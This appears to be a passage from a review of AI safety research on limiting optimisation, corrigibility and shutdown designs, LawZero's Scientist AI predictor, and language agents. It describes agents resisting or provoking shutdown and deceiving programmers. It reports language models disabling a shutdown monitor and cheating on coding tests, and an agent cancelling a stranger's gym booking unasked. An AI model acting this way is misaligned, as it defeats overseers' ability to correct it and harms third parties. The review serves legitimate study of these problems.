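The table applies the guarantee to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 and proxy scores that follow a bell curve.

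| Fraction q the agent chooses from | Proxy gain | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | at least +0.25 |
| 25% | 1.27 | at least +0.29 |
| 10% | 1.75 | no worse than −0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | no worse than −4.1 |

The guarantee is best at moderate pressure, and unlike Goldilocks' Law, it suggests where to stop. The actual result will often be better than the guaranteed one, so a company that followed the table might give up a lot of benefit. The estimate of the correlation r is also least reliable for rare disasters. A sample of 1,000 past decisions will almost certainly contain no one-in-a-million events, but a single one could be bad enough to change r completely.

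In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, limiting the situations an agent reached led to higher true reward in every test environment than limiting only its actions. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than KL to the exact strength of the penalty, which is useful when nobody knows the right strength. However, the researchers could see the true reward in these tests, and a company usually can't.

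Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should change as designers collect more preferences. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

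true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Giving the agent more freedom doesn't help once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because the agent can't tell from the data which of the remaining options are better. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

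Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a curve proportional to the square root of the data explained only 80.3%. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the predicted curve when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The results are good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

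They also found each peak by checking the gold score, which a designer lacks in practice. The rewards in their model follow a bell curve, which rules out rare disasters, so the model is a better guide to when further optimisation becomes wasteful than to when it becomes dangerous.

### What the limits cost

Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without this loss as an open problem. Suppose the company needs a new network design that its engineers would propose once in a billion attempts. An agent that picks from the top 1% of their ideas will almost certainly miss it. The agent would find the design reliably only if q were about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow up to a billion times the engineers' expected harm.

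Competition makes a strict limit hard to keep. Suppose the company relaxes the limit by lowering q from 10% to 1%, while the base risk is one in a million. With bell-curve scores, the average gain in proxy score rises from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations, and the maximum risk per choice rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Managers would notice the gain at once but probably not the added risk, because even with q at 1% the agent has at least a 90% chance of making 1,000 independent choices without a disaster. Better scores and a clean record would then both look like reasons to relax the limit again.

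The base policy may also be unsafe. If it has a 1% chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q at 1% has no useful guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilizers can also fail when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. For example, an engineer's bold repairs might be worthwhile on average because the successes outweigh the failures. A quantilizer with a flawed score could pick mostly the failures without violating the bound on harm, because the bound ignores the benefits that made the repairs worthwhile.

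A way of working that is safe for people may not be safe for an agent that copies it. Engineers make a limited number of changes a day, so their colleagues have time to notice and reverse mistakes. An agent that made the same kinds of changes thousands of times an hour could repeat a mistake across the whole grid before anyone noticed the first one.

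## Agents that accept being shut down or corrected

When an engineer notices the agent repeating a mistake, the company has to be able to stop it. Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably assist with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

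An agent that only maximises its score has no reason to meet any of these requirements. It scores higher if it keeps its current goal, so it has reason to hide any sign that this goal differs from the one its programmers intended. Repairing a shutdown button would take time without raising its score.

The company could penalise deception and interference with the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still benefit from misleading people, so it would look for ways to do so that the designer's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

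### Paying an agent to shut down

The company could instead reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the reward would have to fall within a narrow range. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and that engineers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort lowers the value of continuing to 9. If the reward for shutting down is below 7.75, the agent does better by preventing the press. If the reward is above 10.25, the agent does better by provoking the press, perhaps by doing something harmful. If the effort lowers the value of continuing by only 0.1, the reward must be between about 9.8 and 10.03 to avoid both problems.

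Soares and colleagues examine a method called *utility indifference*, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent then won't give up any expected score to change the chance of a press. But the method has two serious flaws.

One problem is that the agent may create other agents or software that don't obey shutdown commands. Suppose the agent is writing a program to control heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take an extra minute. The agent won't spend that minute, because the adjustment fully compensates it for anything that goes wrong after the shutdown button is pressed.

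The other flaw is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the adjustment would make a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A grid agent of this kind might arrange its own shutdown whenever the month's outage figures looked bad.

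### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the agent a different reason to accept shutdown. The agent tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it. A veto is useful to the agent because it is evidence that the action would have been bad.

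For example, suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent waits for a human who knows which case applies and always decides correctly, the human vetoes the bad action, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

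Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third. Real people may be more likely to err in some cases than in others, and the paper also considers people who err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

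The more confident the agent is, the less human error it tolerates. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting stops being worthwhile once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. An agent that has learned a lot about what people want may therefore stop deferring to them. That can be right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But it is dangerous if the agent is confident and wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful action to propose.

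The result also depends on the agent being uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, so it is willing to learn from people's reactions. But it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal, so it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a grid agent might be unsure how customers weigh long outages against short ones but certain that only outages matter.

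Two further assumptions are that the agent loses nothing by waiting and that the human's decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent could learn in other ways, it might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### When the agent knows things that people don't

Even an agent that wants exactly what its user wants can have reason to bypass the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each, and not running it is worth zero.

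| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running code, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, although it then bypasses the user half the time.

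If the agent could say which type of code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations. Asking would then be worth 2 and would again be the best policy. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can tell a rational human everything it has observed. If it can tell the human only part of this, it may defer less than if it could tell them nothing. Giving the human more information, or the agent less, can also make the agent defer less.

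A capable agent on a power grid would observe far more than it could explain to an engineer in the time available. An engineer who saw it bypass its shutdown switch would also struggle to tell whether it was trying to help the company or pursuing a faulty goal.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The proof assumes that the agent follows several fairly standard rules of consistent choice and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

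Thornley's solution is an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It prefers six coins to five in a long game, but has no preference between any long game and a short game with one coin. This lack of preference differs from indifference. If the agent regarded the short game as exactly as good as both a long game with five coins and a long game with six, consistency would require it to be indifferent between five coins and six. It would then have no reason to collect coins.

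Cullen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, trained agents towards this behaviour in small simulated grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available game lengths. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores one bit, and an agent that picks one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits. The researchers also measured the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of the game. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

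Thorstad objects that an agent can do well on the second measure while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. If it picks each length half the time and collects every coin it can, it gets a perfect score but averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always extended the game would average 100. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

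Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because an agent that values extra time has a reason to resist shutdown. But people object only to some ways of gaining time. The company doesn't want the grid agent to gain an hour by ignoring an engineer, but it may well want it to do so by ordering a spare part early. A rule about length alone treats both the same.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises a different objection. Thornley's agent compares only courses of events that last equally long, so it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It might therefore put effort into preparing to work after a command that will almost certainly stop it.

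### Safety goals that outrank the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the idea of a maximiser but gives it five scores. In order of priority, the agent must:

1. wait for a human's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off future options
5. do its task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation.

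In a simple case, Nayebi's conditions are satisfied by weights of 10 for waiting, 7 for the switch, 6 for telling the truth, 5 for keeping options open and 1 for the task. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for not waiting, and likewise for telling the truth. The scores for the switch and for keeping options open range from −1 to 0, and the task score ranges from −1 to +1. An agent that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly gets −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. An agent that waits but lies, closes off as many options as possible and does its task as badly as possible gets 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. Waiting is better even in this extreme comparison, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that this remains true whatever the human and the agent each know, which avoids the problem in the file example.

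The drawback is that a person has to approve every action. An agent that made thousands of changes an hour would need as many approvals. The company could approve changes in large batches, but its engineers would then be more likely to miss a bad one.

An agent that waits for approval can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves every request. The agent is perfectly corrigible, yet the human would have been better off without its help. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that shutting down does no harm on average and that the human is vigilant, switching the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that this would be better. Such vigilance is hard for an engineer approving a change to software that only the agent fully understands.

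### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused to stop

Hudson's method starts by giving the agent more freedom, with the aim of making it easier to correct. It turns an existing goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. The designer lets the agent refuse any shutdown request or change of goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all requests. It receives this prediction as its score for the action, whether or not it really refuses.
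3. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting requests.
4. The agent maximises only the score for its current action, so it has no future scores to protect.

Suppose the grid agent can restore power directly, which scores 10 on its original goal. If it disables the engineers' override first, the plan takes longer and scores 8. If it leaves the override alone and accepts requests, the engineers have a 50% chance of stopping it, so the plan scores 5. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

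| Plan | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Restore power directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Restore power directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the override first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the override first, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now prefers to restore power directly and accept any request to stop. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The new agent performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, and it lets people stop it partway through an action.

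The new objective scores an action by a prediction, not by what happens afterwards, so it isn't consequentialist. The agent receives the score after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with the scoring system would come too late to change the score. Hudson proves that if an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, any goal that allows such interruptions must be of this kind.

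This design has weaknesses too. The company has to give the agent a real ability to refuse and then rely on a small bonus to stop it from using that ability. Blocking requests must also leave the agent worse off in some way. Hudson accepts that an agent could prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. For example, if the fastest way to restore power happened to cut off the engineers' override, the agent would have no reason to choose another way.

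Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross tiles that might trigger a shutdown to reach a target. It was supposed to disable an unauthorised shutdown tile but leave an authorised one working. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other world, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking certain fruit triggered a change to its goal. Overall, giving the agent a large reward for accepting the change worked about as well as the transformation. But the agent given this reward often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for the fruit that would trigger the change.

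Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their instructions, without further training. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models just had the goal of passing the tests, and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. The transformed goal had no effect on how often they cheated, and they still did so in 92% of cases.

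### Does a request to stop change what the agent wants?

Thorstad questions whether the problem these designs address is as hard as their inventors suppose. The argument for existential risk concerns an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe when people ask it to stop. He argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request, because it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. For example, Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to.

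A request to stop can change an agent's choice by giving it evidence that its plan is dangerous. Suppose a plan has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Engineers always ask the agent to stop when a catastrophe is coming, and they also ask in 1% of other cases. After a request, the agent should estimate the chance of catastrophe at about 1%. If continuing is otherwise worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −10,000, the agent should continue before the request and stop after it. An agent that cares about human preferences has another reason to stop, because ignoring a request is worse than carrying on when nobody has objected.

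Thornley argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if agents are otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore a warning. He also rejects a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), which treats all rewards that fit an agent's training as equally likely. His reason is much the same as his reason for rejecting arguments from counting possible goals.

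His argument is strong against the claim that any capable agent will ignore an urgent warning, but it depends on how bad the agent thinks the catastrophe would be. If the agent in the example valued the catastrophe at −100, it would continue even after the request. An agent with a narrow proxy could realistically do this.

Thorstad also addresses a narrower problem than the company's. The company's engineers also want to be able to stop the agent over ordinary mistakes, such as a bad repair schedule. Because these mistakes do little harm, an agent that weighed each request might often decide that the engineers were being too cautious. Thorstad accepts that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances.

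### Created agents, learned goals and early harm

The designs differ in what their guarantees cover.

| Design | Agents it creates | Learned goals | Harm before anyone intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Not covered | Covered only if the agent aims at what people want and is uncertain enough about it | A reliable human can veto a proposed action in advance |
| Thornley's agents | Not required by the rule about length | Good results in small worlds, but no guarantee | Not covered |
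| Nayebi's five scores | Covered if they inherit all five scores | Covered if errors are small in every situation | A vigilant human can veto each action in advance |
| Hudson's transformation | Covered if designers can identify the actions that create unsafe agents | Tests are encouraging, but the proofs assume that the agent optimises the new goal exactly | Not covered |

Hudson extends the transformation to cover any agents that the original agent creates. The original agent can refuse requests on their behalf, and it is penalised for creating any that aren't corrigible. This requires a list of actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible, but leaves a complete definition for later work. That starting point would miss a script that behaves like an agent, which a coding agent could easily write without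 training anything.

Nayebi assumes that created agents inherit the five scores unchanged. If an attacker overwrites the scores, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a test would also solve the halting problem. Nayebi argues that checks over a limited number of steps would still be practical.

For learned scores, Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or closes off options. With the weights above, suppose the learned total score is never off by more than 0.01, the agent's plans fall short of the best by at most 0.01, and closing off options always scores the full −1. The chance of a violation in a single step is then at most about 8%. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation. Tests can estimate an average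 error much more easily than they can rule out a large error in an untested situation.

The guarantee for many steps also requires an agent that gives very little weight to future rewards. The conditions of Nayebi's proof can hold only if each step's reward counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, because the fourth weight has to be smaller than the three above it. This is stricter than the limit Nayebi gives, which is a third in the most favourable case. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards of agents that look further ahead, which would certainly be necessary for an agent that restores a power grid over several days.

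Training could also make an agent more or less corrigible in ways that none of these proofs describe. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can prevent repeated interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that this guarantee depends on the method and holds only in the limit of long training. The same paper reports Paul Christiano's argument that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because training that rewards deference could make an agent help people correct its remaining faults. An agent that protected its goals during training would instead make its faults harder to correct, and no result yet shows which outcome is more likely.

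An agent's willingness to be shut down helps only if somebody asks in time. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request a change. If the grid agent loosens the safety thresholds and a blackout starts before an engineer has reviewed the change, switching off the agent won't restore the power. Requiring approval in advance would let the engineer stop the change, but only if the engineer recognised the danger. The company could save time by requiring approval only for risky changes, but it would then need a reliable way to identify them.

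## Replacing agents with systems that only predict

The designs for correctable agents all start with an agent that chooses actions to serve an objective, and are meant to limit what it will do. A more drastic response is to avoid building powerful goal-directed agents and rely instead on systems that only answer questions.

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argued that researchers too readily assumed that any superintelligent system must pursue a goal. This assumption comes partly from arguments that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't consistently serve its preferences. Shah pointed out that these arguments apply only to agents that have preferences. A program can choose actions without searching for the ones with the best consequences, however intelligent it is.

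One of Shah's alternatives is a collection of limited services. One service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leaving instructions for the step after that. Each might pursue a goal for its hour, but neither would optimise for the long term.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who replied to Shah in the same discussion, was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. He argued that researchers already have a theory of goal-directed agents, which might one day let them reason rigorously about safety. He added that such agents are efficient by design, while an alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and competition may push it towards imitating an agent. He also argued that a system that relies on people inherits their weaknesses, such as being easy to manipulate.

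Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and that any agent's goal has to come from people. Dai answered that designers could give an agent the goal of doing what idealised people would want, whereas real people might be corrupted before they could choose to defer to such an ideal. Shah accepted this and agreed that the biggest drawback of agents without goals was that they are hard to think about clearly.

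### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Scientist AI is a much more detailed proposal of this kind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio conceived it and founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 5% for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

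Ordinary language models first learn to predict the next words in human writing, so they may also learn to imitate the flattery, deception and self-preservation they find there. Scientist AI's designers want to avoid this by changing the training data. They count only measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and treat every other text as a record that someone said something at a certain time and place. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that if a company announces that its product is safe, the record shows only that the company made the announcement. The Predictor separately uses all the evidence to estimate whether the product is safe.

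The second main idea is *consequence-invariant* training, which means that no part of training may reward or select the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero illustrates the problem this is meant to prevent with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could also learn to cause the outcomes it predicts. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed set of past data. If someone later records the effects of a forecast, that record can only go into the data for a later training run.

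Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion with Shah, had suggested a system that never considers the effects of its own answers and so can't plan to manipulate anyone. The Predictor can forecast those effects if asked, but its training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as neutral in this sense if swapping future events that are equally likely given the past changes only the labels in its answers. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and a published forecast that it will move right makes it more likely to do so. Swapping left and right shows that a neutral predictor can't steer the marker to +10 from everywhere on the line, because any push towards +10 on one side needs a matching push towards −10 on the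 other. But it could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out only some kinds of steering.

Some forecasts also affect whether they come true. Suppose a high forecast of a power shortage makes customers rush to charge their batteries, while a low one doesn't. Forecasts of 5% and 80% might then both be correct once published. The program around the Predictor looks for a probability q that will still be right after publication:

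q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate for statement y in context x, and "do" means that the program publishes q. If several values qualify, the program selects one using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful value. This choice affects the world, so the design moves some agency from the network to the program.

### Why the predictor might be accurate

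The training target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities you get by starting with initial beliefs about how the world might work and updating them on the data by the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it aims at this target regardless of the consequences of its answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

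Their argument for accuracy has four steps:

1. The new form of the data gives the Predictor true statements to learn from. It is true that the Flat Earth Society made a claim even if the claim is false.
2. Whenever someone claims X, training must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. A second network, the Explainer, proposes explanations in plain language, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. One fact, such as that a drug works, can explain many separate reports.
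3. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior.
4. Confident mistakes therefore become rare. At one setting, for example, a mistake means that the Predictor gives more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

Bengio and colleagues prove the fourth step, but their proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask.

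One objection to the second step is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "people would say X", because almost all the data outside science consists of things people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning, since whatever meaning it learns has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all at once, but they accept that this needs testing. Their expectation is more plausible for subjects such as the weather, where what people say is constantly checked against measurements, than for questions such as whether a plan would manipulate people, where most of the evidence is opinion.

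### The safety bound

Training may stop before the Predictor reaches its target, and some imperfect versions might be dangerous. Scientist AI therefore also uses the Predictor as a *guardrail* on its own answers. It estimates how much releasing an answer, compared with giving none, would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that the steps would work at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure would cause harm at 30%, so the program withholds the figure.

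Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use, even with the guardrail, raises the logarithm of the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by how far their training scores are from perfect. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

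The proof just adds up the groups, so the result is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

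The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because the same network judges every message, and a network that misses one form of manipulation will probably miss it again. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant mistakes barely affected the training score.

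The argument for C being small is that training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. To test whether R is small, researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. They couldn't measure R just by sampling random networks, because almost none would score as well as a trained one.

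Bengio and colleagues also consider the possibility that a hidden goal-seeker emerges inside the network by chance. They argue that it would have to either make the same rare pattern of coordinated mistakes or reveal itself in the Explainer's stated reasons. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so the stated reasons could miss them.

The bound doesn't cover important harms caused by honest and uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built around a Predictor. For example, it would not apply if a guardrail on the power grid caused a blackout by wrongly approving one loosened threshold.

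The wider safety argument also assumes that a perfect Predictor with a guardrail would stay safe for as long as it is used. Limiting the risk of each answer isn't enough, because small risks can add up over many answers, as they can over a quantilizer's many choices. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget but leave the details to later work.

### What LawZero has built so far

Scientist AI is still mainly a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting the training data but don't provide a finished method. They also specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. However, they say experiments with adapted versions of existing models could provide evidence.

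LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

Research listed on LawZero's website includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked it which one. The models often answered perfectly. Developers use one of the types of disturbance they tested during training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This is relevant to AI safety in general, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

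### A predictor in charge of actions

Shah remarked that a system that only proves or disproves statements has no goal, but that asking it for the best action and then carrying out the answer creates goal-directed behaviour. Suppose the electricity company writes a program that generates 1,000 maintenance plans, uses the Predictor to forecast the number of outages under each, and carries out the plan with the fewest. An honest Predictor would correctly forecast that loosening the safety thresholds reduces outages, so the program would loosen them. The whole system behaves like the original grid agent, even though the Predictor has no goal.

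Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor can be an agent. The design still has an advantage, because the goal is written in the program, where the company can read it and add a second question about the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An honest answer would rule out the loosened thresholds. But the company has to think of the question and word it so that it covers the harm.

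Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their definition needn't be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This is reasonable for a Predictor that doesn't search for gaps in the definition, but an agent whose plans the guardrail checks may find gaps by proposing plans until one passes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 3,000 harmful plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. If the company stopped the agent for investigation after ten refusals, the chance would be about 1%.

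The guardrail also has to predict harm in a world that keeps changing. The safety argument compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with reality. If nothing in the data suggests that a new combination of settings could cause a blackout, even a guardrail that matches the posterior exactly may approve it.

Withholding approval can be dangerous too. If a power line fails and the guardrail blocks the agent's response, the delay could cause a blackout. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the cautious option and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

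Lu and Bengio see the Predictor as one of several safeguards. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. They would combine these estimates with limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks and, where necessary, human approval.

### Competing with agents

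In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, acting as a guardrail on agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. They argue that forming hypotheses and designing experiments don't require human-like agency. But a company that wants its software maintained needs someone or something to act on Scientist AI's forecasts. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. So at least at first, it would make agents safer rather than replace them.

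Bengio and colleagues address the worry about competition by arguing that the surrounding program can search databases, run code and use other tools while the Predictor stays neutral. However, they rule out training the Predictor on the downstream results of its own interactions. Learning from such results is a standard way to make agents better at long tasks, so a system built around the Predictor might be less capable than its rivals. Nobody can measure any difference until a trained Predictor exists.

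Competition could also select predictors for their consequences, even if developers follow the training rules that exclude such selection. This would happen if customers kept whichever predictor led to results they liked.

### Agents with goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a middle position. They favour *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, a language agent named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him.

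Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce three problems. The first is a badly specified reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. Researchers could simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks. The second problem is that an agent can learn the wrong goal in training, which a clear written goal should help prevent. The third is that people can't tell why a neural network acts as it does, whereas they can read a language agent's plans.

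They use Carlsmith's estimates to illustrate how much this might matter if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue complex plans towards a wide range of goals. Each probability in the table assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 4% |
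| Some AGI systems seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall risk | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the sizes of these reductions to illustrate their judgement that language agents are much safer. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, and neither comes from observing agents.

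Many of today's agents are built on language models, and people do give them goals in ordinary sentences. This makes crude misunderstandings like the Lego one much easier to avoid, but understanding a goal isn't enough to make an agent safe. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user hadn't asked for that, and the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

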